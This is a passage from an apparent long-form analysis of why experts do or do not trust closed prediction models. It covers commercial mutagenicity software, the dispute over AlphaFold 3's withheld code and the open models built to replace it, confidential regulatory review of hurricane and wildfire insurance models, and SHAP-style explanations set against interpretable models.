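That is a large gain, but these percentages, like a positive predictive value, vary with how common mutagens are. Hindsight may also make the experts look more accurate than they are, because a company can score their judgements only on chemicals with known laboratory results. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* argues that, with expert review, predictions are about as accurate as the Ames test is reproducible. Neither challenge project tested this claim, because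 both scored the software without a reviewer.

### Why toxicologists accept closed products

Toxicologists use these products partly to comply with ICH M7, which calls for predictions when a company has no laboratory data. But Sutter and colleagues found that most companies already used an expert-rule system before the guideline existed, so regulation can't fully explain their use.

The products give toxicologists evidence they can assess without seeing the model's formula. Some list similar chemicals with their laboratory results and how the model performed on each. Toxicologists know enough chemistry to judge whether the comparison is good, whereas the nurses at Duke could not tell physicians why the sepsis model had flagged a patient. Many products also decline to classify molecules outside their domain, so users know where the model is likely to fail.

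Users can build a record of the software's performance through laboratory tests. In *Screening for Ames mutagenicity of food flavor chemicals by (quantitative) structure-activity relationship*, researchers ran 3,942 flavourings through Derek Nexus and CASE Ultra, then tested ten that the software had predicted to be positive. Nine were mutagens. Companies with a licence can also run chemicals they have already tested through a product, as Roche did. By contrast, biologists could at first use the closed model AlphaFold 3 only through a restricted web server.

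Recognition by regulators probably matters at least as much. A toxicologist who follows ICH M7 knows what a negative result permits and can point to an agreed procedure if the prediction proves wrong. The staff using the surgical risk score in Singapore had no guidance on what to do with a result. Recognition does not mean that an official has examined the product's code, whereas expert reviewers do examine the code of some confidential hurricane models.

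### The complaints that remain

When suppliers keep their training data secret, customers can't directly check how independent two models' predictions are. The OECD gives more weight to agreement between models that differ in their training data, methods or descriptors. Many suppliers started from the same public Ames results, so an expert-rule product and a statistical one may agree because their data share the same gap or the same faulty test. Suppliers could help by reporting how much their data overlap, perhaps through a third party that keeps the chemicals confidential.

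Some chemicals are hard for commercial software to assess, however much the vendor discloses. *A local QSAR model based on the stability of nitrenium ions* (Furukawa, Ono and colleagues, 2022) reports that commercial tools have difficulty predicting the toxicity of aromatic amines, which chemists often use in making drugs. The researchers, at the drug company Mitsubishi Tanabe, built a model for these chemicals that they could share with others. It estimates the stability of a reactive form of the molecule, which gives an expert a chemical reason to accept or overrule the commercial prediction.

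Users also have to handle molecules that the software does not classify. In *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, Amberg and colleagues (2019) used companies' confidential data to estimate how often different combinations of results would lead someone to clear a mutagen by mistake. An "out of domain" result is not a negative, and they stress that it needs thorough expert review.

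Reviewers may still reach different conclusions, however. *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*, from a 2016 meeting in Tokyo, notes that scientists had not agreed on a procedure for expert judgement. Researchers have since proposed several frameworks, but ICH M7 specifies none. Lhasa Limited's *Strengthening mutagenicity and genotoxicity assessment with complementary (Q)SAR* now says the main question is how confidently and transparently people interpret the outputs. Lhasa sells the software and benefits from this focus on interpretation, but the models' accuracy still matters, because the average model in the challenges missed roughly 40% to 50% of mutagens.

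Software updates can change a prediction while a drug is still in development. Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues note in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* that suppliers typically release a new version every year, while a drug takes six or seven years to develop. An impurity that the software cleared at the start could be predicted positive just before the company applies for approval. The new prediction may well be better, but the company then has to explain the change or run the test it had skipped.

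## AlphaFold 3 and the biologists

Toxicologists accept secret software partly because experts can review each prediction. Biologists who study the shapes of molecules, by contrast, had embraced AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind neural network that anyone could download but whose calculations nobody could follow in detail. When Google DeepMind released its successor, AlphaFold 3, without the code in May 2024, more than 1,050 scientists endorsed a letter of protest. Both networks are inscrutable but only AlphaFold 3 was secret, so this case separates secrecy from inscrutability better than most.

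AlphaFold 2 predicts how a protein's chain of amino acids folds into a three-dimensional shape. Working this out by experiment often took a year or more. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold* that more than 3 million researchers have used the free database of its predictions, which covers over 200 million proteins.

Because the code was open, scientists could also experiment on the network. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* describes work by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, whose team built a version they could retrain. After training only on helices, a common shape within proteins, it could still predict the rough geometry of sheets, another common shape. The team learned something about how well the network works on unfamiliar proteins, though they could not trace how it reached an answer.

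### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

AlphaFold 3 predicts how several molecules fit together, including proteins, DNA, RNA and ligands (the small molecules that make up most drugs). Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The network first builds a table with an entry for every pair of units, such as two amino acids. It revises the table in 48 successive blocks, then starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a structure that fits the table.

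Each entry in the table consists of 128 numbers. For a protein of 400 amino acids, the table holds about 20 million numbers (400 × 400 × 128), which the network revises 48 times. Publishing the code would let a biologist print all of them, but the biologist still couldn't tell from them why the network predicted a particular structure.

The network does estimate its own errors. During training, it generated complete structures and compared them with the real ones, and a separate part of it learned to predict how far off they were. Users get several scores with each structure:

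| Score | What it estimates | What a biologist can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT | How accurate the structure is around each atom, from 0 to 100 | Disregard unreliable regions |
| PAE | The error in one part's position when another part is lined up correctly | Check whether two parts are in the right place relative to each other |
| PDE | The error in the distance between two parts | Check a particular contact |
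| ipTM | How well the molecules fit together where they meet, from 0 to 1 | Decide whether to believe that they bind as shown |

In one complex of several proteins, the predicted aligned error (PAE) indicated high confidence in two pairings that the model predicted correctly and the least confidence in two that it got wrong. Abramson and colleagues call the scores well calibrated, but their analysis did not exclude proteins similar to those in the training data, so the scores may be less reliable for unusual molecules.

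Biologists also need their own knowledge to catch some errors. The protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when a drug is, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

### A paper without code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. Readers got pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm that a computer cannot run) and a free web server for non-commercial use. The server allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only ligands from a fixed list, so users could not enter new drug candidates.

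Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature*. He asked repeatedly for the code, did not get it, and told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. He then joined Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, and eight others in a letter to the journal, which they submitted on 14 May, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

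The final version, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues' *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024), objects that the missing code compromised peer review and that the server's limits kept scientists from verifying the AlphaFold 3 paper's broad claims. One central claim was that the model could predict how new drug-like molecules bind, which outsiders could not test at all. They could have written their own program from the pseudocode, but the signatories expected this to take months.

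The cap of ten predictions a day was a serious obstacle even for molecules that the server accepted. For the antibody results, the developers ran the model from 1,000 random starting points per complex and kept the prediction with the highest confidence. If each start counted as one prediction, repeating this under the cap would take 100 days for one complex and more than 19 years for all 71 complexes in the test.

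### Biosecurity and commerce

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers factors including biosecurity. But DeepMind had not presented AlphaFold 3 as dangerous. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), Griffin, Howard and colleagues at the company wrote that they had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the model could be "safely released". They thought it added no material risk compared with existing tools.

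That statement came out with the server, which blocked a few viral proteins. Users could remove such a filter from code they had downloaded, so DeepMind may have thought open code somewhat riskier. It also acknowledged a commercial motive. A *Nature* news report, excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, says the company first defended the server as a balance between access for research and protecting commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off that helped develop AlphaFold 3, was using the model to design drugs.

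*Nature* also defended its decision in an editorial, arguing that private organisations do most of the world's research without publishing it in peer-reviewed journals, and that journals should encourage them to submit their work. This argument is reasonable if the alternative was no paper, but peer review is less useful when reviewers cannot run the program. AlQuraishi and Wankowicz told GEN that the journal was applying a double standard because it expects academics to provide their code.

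### The release and its terms

After the letter had gathered more than 500 signatures, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They did so in November 2024, as a short note in *Nature* records (Abramson, Adler and colleagues' *Addendum*). The release contained the inference code, which runs a trained model, but a user also needs the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. The request form for the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* sets these conditions:

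- Only people at non-commercial organisations can get the weights, and Google decides each request at its sole discretion.
- Nobody may use the weights or the predictions for commercial purposes, including research on behalf of a company.
- Nobody may use the predictions to train a similar model.
- Each file contains an identifier that links it to the request.

Boston University tells researchers on its computing cluster that each must request a personal copy of the AlphaFold 3 weights, and that its staff cannot intervene if DeepMind refuses. Despite its title, BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* says the release was not entirely open source.

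At first, the code also had a non-commercial licence. By June 2026, the code page for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* listed the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but the weights were still restricted. A drug company could therefore run the code only if it trained its own weights.

### What the biologists rejected

The protesters did not seem to distrust the predictions. Wankowicz told GEN that scientists wanted access because they knew this was "probably really good science". Dunbrack called AlphaFold 2 wonderful and said the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 were a big step backwards.

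Biologists also used the closed server heavily. Hassabis and colleagues report more than 8 million predictions by November 2025, or about 14,000 a day since the launch. 700 people using a full quota of 20 every day would produce the same number. DeepMind raised the daily limit to 20 within weeks, and *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* gives a later limit of 30. The total is the company's own figure and does not measure how many predictions changed laboratory work.

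The heaviest users and the angriest protesters may have been different people. Dunbrack said that a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins could manage with a few jobs on the server, while researchers who develop methods need to run thousands. Nobody has reported how many of the signatories used the server, so the overlap between the two groups is unknown.

Much of the anger concerned the purpose of a scientific paper. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies have a right to profit from their inventions, and wrote that the amount of disclosure would have been appropriate for an announcement on a company website. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* likewise suggested a preprint or a blog post. They objected that *Nature* had approved results that other scientists could not reproduce, and a biologist can share that objection while still believing the results.

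The protesters also had practical interests. They had used AlphaFold 2's code to build faster servers and new methods for designing proteins, and they could not do the same with AlphaFold 3. We can't tell how many would have signed if the server had met all their needs but the code had stayed secret.

Still, the AlphaFold 3 case is evidence against the claim that experts reject a closed model because they doubt its predictions. The biologists had unusually good reasons to trust the model. They knew AlphaFold 2's record, got a confidence score with every prediction, and could often test a structure by experiment. A hospital buying its first risk score from an unfamiliar supplier has none of these advantages.

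### Building a substitute

Hospitals that disliked Epic's secrecy could not easily rebuild its sepsis model because they did not have its training data. AlphaFold 3 was easier to rebuild because its developers trained it on public data, mainly the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures determined by experiment. The paper also described the design in detail and included pseudocode, which AlQuraishi's group was using to build a replica within weeks.

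Several teams succeeded. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Boltz, the start-up Chai Discovery built Chai-1, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built Protenix. A consortium of academic and industrial researchers released OpenFold3 in 2025. Woody Sherman of the drug company Psivant Therapeutics chairs the consortium's executive committee, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

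These efforts largely worked. A *Nature* news report from February 2026, reprinted in Scientific American as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, says that models patterned on AlphaFold 3 nearly match its performance. Some also have added capabilities. For example, Boltz-2, released in 2025, predicts how strongly a drug candidate binds to a protein, which chemists usually estimate with slow physics-based calculations.

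More open models appeared in 2026. In May, Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which also predicts complexes of molecules. OpenDDE, a drug discovery model, followed in July with a licence that permits commercial use, according to Toolome's *OpenDDE*.

Drug companies had more reason than academics to want a substitute, because AlphaFold 3's terms exclude them. They can run an open model with a suitable licence, train their own or pay for access to a closed one. Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis have all signed deals with Isomorphic Labs. These companies will be able to judge its models without seeing the code, by testing whether the resulting compounds work in the laboratory. That takes years, and as the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe pointed out when AlphaFold 3 appeared, a better structure doesn't make a drug more likely to pass toxicity tests or survive metabolism in the liver.

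### Isomorphic's closed models

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a set of models that it kept entirely proprietary. The 27-page technical report gives results but little indication of how to achieve them. The company says that IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard benchmark and predicts binding strength better than Boltz-2 and physics-based methods.

AlQuraishi, who had criticised *Nature* over AlphaFold 3, told the journal's reporter that IsoDDE was a major advance, "on the scale of an AlphaFold4". Its results on molecules very different from its training data impressed him most, and he inferred that the company must have done something new. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," he added. He was willing to believe results he could not check, probably in part because the same developers had been right before. This time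 Isomorphic had also published the results as a company report, where the 2024 letter had said such limited disclosure belonged.

Reputation is weaker evidence than a test, and so far the figures for IsoDDE come from the company that sells access to it. Outsiders now have suitable data for a test. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reports that the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with ligands attached, along with its own open model. Anyone can run an open model on these structures, but Isomorphic would have to run IsoDDE itself or let someone else.

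It could do this without revealing its methods by entering a blind test, as suppliers of toxicity software did in Japan. AlphaFold 2 became well known through such a test in 2020. To test IsoDDE, the organisers would need unpublished structures.

Scientists disagree about whether they can build a substitute for IsoDDE as they did for AlphaFold 3. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, says its models are "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the company does not plan to reveal how they work. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from extra data. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now leads the organisation Boltz, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team is still making gains with public data.

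Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to AAP's *Isomorphic Labs secures $2.1 Billion funding*. Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* puts its fundraising for the year at $5 billion, compared with $110 million for Boltz. If Corso is right, open teams may catch up despite having less money, as they nearly did with AlphaFold 3. But if Isomorphic's lead depends on drug companies' unpublished structures, academics will not be able to reproduce it even if they work out the algorithm.

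## Hurricane and wildfire loss models in insurance

US insurers rely on hurricane models to price home insurance, although the suppliers keep much of the design secret and the models are hard to test. An outsider could test IsoDDE on a few hundred unpublished protein structures, but a similar test of a hurricane model would take centuries, because a severe hurricane may strike a given stretch of coast only once in a hundred years. In Florida, experts inspect each model in confidence, and a state commission then votes in public on whether to accept it. California began a confidential review of wildfire models in 2025. The practitioners here are mainly actuaries, who work out what an insurer has to charge, and underwriters at reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

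### From simulated storms to insured losses

A catastrophe model contains a large catalogue of simulated events. Each hurricane has a track, a strength and an expected yearly frequency. For each storm, the model estimates the wind at every building the insurer covers and then the damage, which depends on features such as the building's roof and materials. Finally, it applies the policy terms. If a storm does $40,000 of damage to a $400,000 house and the owner has to pay the first $8,000, the insurer pays the remaining $32,000. The insured loss from the storm is the total of these payments across all the buildings.

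To set prices, an actuary needs the average annual loss:

average annual loss = Σ (yearly rate of event × insured loss from event)

Here is the calculation for an imaginary insurer that faces only three possible storms:

| Storm | Yearly rate | Insured loss | Rate × loss | Yearly rate of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (once in 10 years) | $20 million | $2 million | 0.125 |
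| B | 0.02 (once in 50 years) | $200 million | $4 million | 0.025 |
| C | 0.005 (once in 200 years) | $1,000 million | $5 million | 0.005 |

The average annual loss is $11 million, which the insurer has to collect from its customers every year before covering any expenses. The last column gives points on the exceedance curve, which shows how often losses of at least a given size occur. If storms arrive independently, an event with yearly rate r has a 1 − e^(−r) chance of happening in any year. The insurer therefore has an 11.8% chance of losing at least $20 million in a single storm next year, and a 2.5% chance of losing at least $200 million.

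Insurers use the curve to decide how much reinsurance to buy. They look up a probable maximum loss on it, such as the loss that storms reach or exceed once every 100 years on average, which is $200 million in this example.

Storm C accounts for nearly half of the average annual loss, but few insurers would have a claim from such a storm in their records. There is a 78% chance that ten years will pass without storm B or C. An insurer that based its prices on those ten years would expect to lose about $2 million a year, less than a fifth of the true average.

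### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992, most insurers estimated catastrophe losses from the premiums they collected and did not monitor how much property they covered, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Reinsurers trusted formulas that had made money for decades. In that time, no major hurricane had come ashore near a heavily populated area, while the value of coastal property had risen sharply. Hurricane Hugo cost insurers only $4 billion in 1989, which made them more complacent.

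Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR), the first catastrophe modelling company, in 1987. It had about 30 clients, mostly reinsurers in London, when Hurricane Andrew struck just south of Miami on 24 August 1992. Within hours, AIR used its model to estimate insured losses of about $13 billion. According to Insurance Journal's *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022), Clark faxed the figure to clients, who couldn't believe it. One bet her five pounds that the loss would not exceed $6 billion. Clark did not fully believe the number herself, and in *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today* she recalls an underwriter at Lloyd's of London asking how much "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base" could cost.

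Hurricane Andrew caused $15.5 billion in insured losses, $15 billion of it in Florida, according to *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew*, published by Verisk, which now owns AIR. AIR's estimate of $13 billion was about 16% too low. Accounts differ on whether that figure was meant as a minimum or a maximum. Clark says she told clients that losses could exceed it, while Churney and Ma (2012), who worked at AIR, wrote that the estimate was "as high as" $13 billion. Either way, it was far closer to the actual loss than the underwriters' guesses were.

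Andrew tested only the model's damage estimates, though, because AIR already knew where the storm had come ashore and how strong it was. The result showed very little about whether the model had the right yearly hurricane rates, which matter just as much for prices.

The models then spread quickly. Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) described how new reinsurers in Bermuda used them in place of rules of thumb. Clark said in Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017) that the structure of the models has not fundamentally changed since before the storm.

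Insurers therefore ignored a type of closed model and later adopted it, although the suppliers still hadn't disclosed how it worked. The recorded objections were that the estimate seemed absurdly high and that the old methods worked; none were about AIR keeping its formula secret. Most of these accounts come from Clark and AIR, who had reason to emphasize that they were right. The storm also caused reinsurers heavy losses, which gave them reason to want a better method even if they doubted this one.

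### How Florida inspects a secret model

When insurers began using the models to justify higher prices, regulators had to evaluate the models. Vendors refused to explain their trade secrets at public meetings, where competitors could listen. According to a Florida Senate analysis, copying a model could destroy its value.

The state legislature created a panel of experts in 1995. The 2025 report of the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) sets out its procedure. By law, the 12 members include the state's insurance consumer advocate, an actuary from an insurer, and university experts in statistics, meteorology, computer systems and structural engineering. The review has five main steps:

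1. The supplier submits a public document explaining how its model meets each of the Commission's standards. These fall into six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability (how wind damages buildings), actuarial and computer.
2. The Commission's Professional Team, a group of hired experts, visits the supplier and audits the model, including the parts that the supplier keeps secret.
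3. If the team finds a fault, the supplier has to work out the correction itself, and the team checks the result.
4. Commission members discuss the trade secrets with the supplier in a closed meeting. Nobody may keep a phone or take notes away, and the supplier collects its 18 numbered copies of the presentation before anyone leaves.
5. The members vote in public, one by one.

Six models passed under the standards adopted in 2023: one each from Verisk, Moody's, Cotality, Karen Clark & Company and Impact Forecasting, plus Florida's own public model. An insurer that uses an accepted model in a rate filing may not adjust it. This keeps insurers from changing the results in their own favor, but it also prevents actuaries from correcting a model they disagree with. Widespread use in Florida is therefore weak evidence that actuaries trust the models. Under the *2025 Florida Statutes*, the state's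 insurance regulators still make the final decisions on rates when an insurer uses an accepted model.

The Commission also has rules for errors found after acceptance, which suggests that it expects its experts to miss some. If correcting an error changes the expected loss in any ZIP code by no more than 1%, the supplier can usually fix the model while insurers continue to use it. If the change is larger, the Commission suspends its acceptance immediately and gives the supplier 60 days to revise the model.

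Florida's public model gives regulators another check on private models. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, insurers supply data on their losses and the property they cover, and the regulator can use the model when it reviews rate filings. The public model must pass the same review as private ones, and has passed under every set of standards since 2006. If a private model predicts much higher losses than the public one for the same houses, the regulator can demand an explanation without seeing the private formula.

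### Why approved models still disagree

The Commission reviews each model independently and doesn't require it to agree with the others. Its 1% limit applies to corrections to a single model, not to differences between suppliers' models.

Two models of the three imaginary storms could differ only in how often storm C occurs. If the second model uses a rate of once in 100 years instead of once in 200, the average annual loss rises 45%, from $11 million to $16 million, and the 100-year probable maximum loss rises from $200 million to $1 billion. Real catalogues contain far more storms, so one changed rate would matter less, but suppliers' models can also differ in many rates and in the damage from each storm.

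The historical record is often too short to show which model is right. Over 150 years, one model predicts an average of 1.5 storms like C and the other predicts 0.75, so a record with exactly one would be consistent with both. Experts could therefore inspect the two models, find no mistake in either and accept both.

Each supplier runs its model on the same data from Florida's hurricane fund and reports expected losses by ZIP code, so anyone can see some of the disagreement between models. These comparisons help regulators because an insurer that can choose among approved models has a reason to pick the one that supports the price it wants.

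### What the buyer still has to check

In 2000, the US Actuarial Standards Board adopted a professional standard for actuaries using models outside their own expertise. The board revised it in 2021 as ASOP 38, a standard on catastrophe modelling. Actuaries need a basic understanding of the model, though they do not have to be able to check the meteorology. They must also consider whether the model suits the purpose, whether experts have validated it and how far to rely on those experts.

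An outside review can supply much of the evidence about a model, but reviewers can't know whether an insurer has entered its data correctly. A sound model can still produce a bad estimate if the insurer's records omit the roof type of half the houses it covers. Checking the data is part of the actuary's job and doesn't require access to the vendor's trade secrets.

US bank supervisors left more of the checking to the buyer. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, told banks to validate both the models they bought and those they built. Banks were to ask suppliers for test results and, if they could not see the code, rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the outputs with other models. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* announced replacement guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance still covers the validation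 of vendor models, but it excludes generative AI and is mainly aimed at banks with over $30 billion in assets. The bulletin says the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, so FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* overstates the guidance when it says the agencies "required" validation, by the bank or an outside party, and monitoring.

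### California's wildfire models

California did not let insurers use catastrophe models to project their total wildfire losses until it adopted new rules in December 2024. Before then, insurers had to base those projections on past claims, although wildfire models had existed for more than 20 years and every other state allowed them, according to the California Department of Insurance (2025). Insurers that use the models must now commit to selling more policies in high-risk areas.

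The California Department of Insurance reviews models through a voluntary procedure called a Pre-Application Required Information Determination (PRID), run by an official called the Model Advisor. Anyone may apply to take part, but all participants must accept a nondisclosure agreement (*PRID Procedure Q&A*, 2025). The supplier presents its model, answers questions and runs test cases chosen by the Model Advisor. The Model Advisor then lists the information an insurer must provide when using the model in a rate application. This information stays confidential until an insurer files such an application, and then becomes public.

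| | Florida hurricane review | California wildfire review |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A 12-member commission, by public vote | The Model Advisor |
| Who sees confidential material | Commission members, staff and hired experts | The department and participants who accept a nondisclosure agreement |
| Main checks | Inspection at the supplier's offices | Documents, presentations and test cases run by the supplier |
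| What becomes public | The supplier's written submission, but not its trade secrets | The required information, once an insurer files |

Verisk's model was the first to be reviewed, in a five-month process that began in February 2025 and included 13 meetings. The test cases varied the vegetation that could burn, building features and policy terms. In the California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025), the Model Advisor concluded that the results were consistent with the method Verisk had described and that the model met the state's standards. The determination lasts four years unless Verisk changes the model substantially. Models from Karen Clark & Company and Moody's also passed in 2025.

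Regulatory review doesn't always end in approval. The California Department of Insurance ended its review of a Cotality wildfire model without a determination, soon after starting on the part that simulates fires. It began reviewing a newer version in January 2026. By August, Cotality had returned with another model, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Third time lucky?* (2026). Cotality's hurricane models have passed review in Florida since the 1990s, so a supplier's record with one kind of disaster doesn't guarantee approval for another.

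The insurer Mercury was reportedly the first to use the Verisk model in a rate filing. It requested an average increase of 6.9%, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The California Department of Insurance approved the filing in December 2025. Mercury committed to adding more than 6,000 policies within two years and more than 38,000 in the long term, according to the department's *Mercury Insurance and CSAA Expand Homeowners Coverage* (2025).

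### Objections to confidential evidence

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog took part in the Verisk review and remains the procedure's most persistent critic. Its main legal objection rests on Proposition 103, a California law on insurance rates. In testimony before the rules took effect, Consumer Watchdog (2024) argued that the law requires public disclosure of everything an insurer gives the commissioner to support a rate application, which would make a separate procedure for keeping model information confidential illegal.

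The department responds that the required information becomes public when an insurer relies on the model. But the Model Advisor also considers confidential material that may not end up on the required list. The public would then see the evidence the Model Advisor selected but could not judge whether something important was missing.

Consumer Watchdog's *Broken Promise* also objects that suppliers don't have to give regulators or the public access to the models. The department chose the test cases, but Verisk ran them. A regulator with its own copy could keep trying unusual inputs until something looked wrong. When the supplier runs the model, the regulator has to think of the right tests in advance and trust that the outputs come from the version insurers will use.

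Consumer Watchdog's concern about conflicts of interest is partly convincing. It notes that Berkshire Hathaway, which owns insurers, is the largest shareholder in Moody's, and that the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock are the largest in Verisk. The point about fund managers is weak because they hold large stakes in most big American companies. A simpler concern is that insurers buy the suppliers' models and may prefer one that justifies higher prices, although a model that overstates losses could also make them pay more for reinsurance.

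Cost may keep other critics away. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Letter Granting Petition to Participate* (2025), Consumer Watchdog could request compensation only after the department had resolved a later rate application based on the model. Until then, a group has to pay its own experts. The department's *Initiation of PRID Procedure* (2026) lists only five participants besides the supplier when the review of Cotality's newer model began, three from an insurance agency and two from a local fire-safety group.

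Consumer Watchdog has also attacked the results. Balber (2026), in *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes*, reports that ten insurers sought increases totalling $571 million while adding only 12,000 policies, or about $47,000 per new policy. This suggests that customers have so far received little in return, but it isn't evidence that the models are wrong, because an accurate model would also raise prices if past claims understated the danger of fire.

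The department's defence of confidentiality depends on the public being able to examine models at the filing stage, and another change may weaken that defence. In October 2026, Consumer Watchdog objected to new rules for an alternative way of approving rates. *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates* (Balber, 2026) says the rules shut out the public. If that is right, information could become public without anyone being able to use it.

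California also plans a public wildfire model. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Public Wildfire Model*, a law signed in October 2025 followed a recommendation that a group of universities build a publicly accessible model. If it works as Florida's does, outsiders will be able to compare its results with those of the private models, but the comparison won't explain why the results differ.

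### What inspectors can establish

Confidential inspection can be much more thorough than a model card. Experts with full access can check whether the software follows the documented method and whether the damage estimates are based on engineering. They can also look for illogical results, such as a stronger roof that increases the predicted loss.

Inspecting a model is much less useful for checking whether its predictions about rare disasters are correct. The Florida Commission calls a model "accurate" if it meets the Commission's standards, and says this does not necessarily mean that the model conforms exactly to known facts. It calls a model "reliable" if repeated runs give statistically similar results without known bias. A model that consistently predicted the worst storms at half their true rate could meet both definitions if nobody knew the true rate. Sepsis, by contrast, is common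 enough that the Michigan researchers could check Epic's scores against less than a year of cases.

People outside the review also have to decide whether to trust the reviewers, and Florida gives them reasons to. The law specifies which kinds of experts sit on the Commission, the consumer advocate can see the trade secrets, and every vote is on the record. The Commission acknowledges that its members' expertise brings inherent conflicts of interest, but members may not vote if they stand to gain or lose money directly. In California, one official decides, and critics who see a flaw in the confidential material can't describe it publicly.

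Reviewers could at least build a better record of how accurately models predict damage, since every major storm or fire provides a test. A vendor could leave a sealed copy of its model with the reviewer before each hurricane season. After a storm, the reviewer would enter the measured winds, compare the predicted losses with insurers' claims, and publish the error without revealing the formula. A decade of results would still not establish how often a storm like Andrew will occur, but actuaries would know how far to trust the damage estimates.

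## Experiments on explanations and trust

Florida's inspectors examine the secret parts of a hurricane model so that actuaries don't have to. A more common proposal is to show users how a model works, or at least why it gave a particular output. The field cases can't isolate the effect of showing users this information, but researchers can do so in an experiment by giving all participants the same predictions and varying only what they see of the model.

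### Readable models and post hoc explanations

A supplier can build a model simple enough for a person to follow, such as a points score or a few if-then rules, or it can keep a complex model and add a post hoc explanation. Hong and colleagues describe several kinds. Some methods approximate the whole model with a simpler one. Others explain one prediction at a time: LIME and SHAP give each input a weight, while a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For images, a heat map marks the areas that influenced the model most.

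SHAP uses the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the "winnings" are the difference between this prediction and the average one. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's average prediction when it has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the change in the prediction when the model also gets input i. In effect, the method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes.

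Suppose a sepsis model has two inputs, the patient's lactate level and whether the patient is on antibiotics. For one patient, it gives these predictions:

| Inputs the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| High lactate only | 15% |
| Antibiotics only | 25% |
| Both | 45% |

With two inputs, both weights are ½:

- Lactate: ½ × (15 − 5) + ½ × (45 − 25) = 15 points
- Antibiotics: ½ × (25 − 5) + ½ × (45 − 15) = 25 points

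The shares add up to 40 points, the gap between this patient's risk and the average. The Hopkins sepsis alert, TREWS, uses a simpler method that replaces one value at a time with the average. That method would give 20 points for lactate and 30 for antibiotics. The total of 50 is 10 too many because the method double-counts the extra risk from having both inputs together.

A nurse who sees "antibiotics: +25" can't conclude that stopping the antibiotics would make the patient safer, because the number describes how the model calculated its score, not what causes sepsis. Nor can she tell whether 45% of such patients really have sepsis, since the explanations look just as neat when the model is badly calibrated. The contributions would also change if the software compared her patient with others in intensive care instead of with the whole hospital. The list could still help her if antibiotics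 are at the top, because she can then work out that the alert mostly repeats a doctor's suspicion, which was the main fault of Epic's first sepsis model.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She points out that a post hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. Heat maps can also fail to explain a model's answer. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it shows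 a flute.

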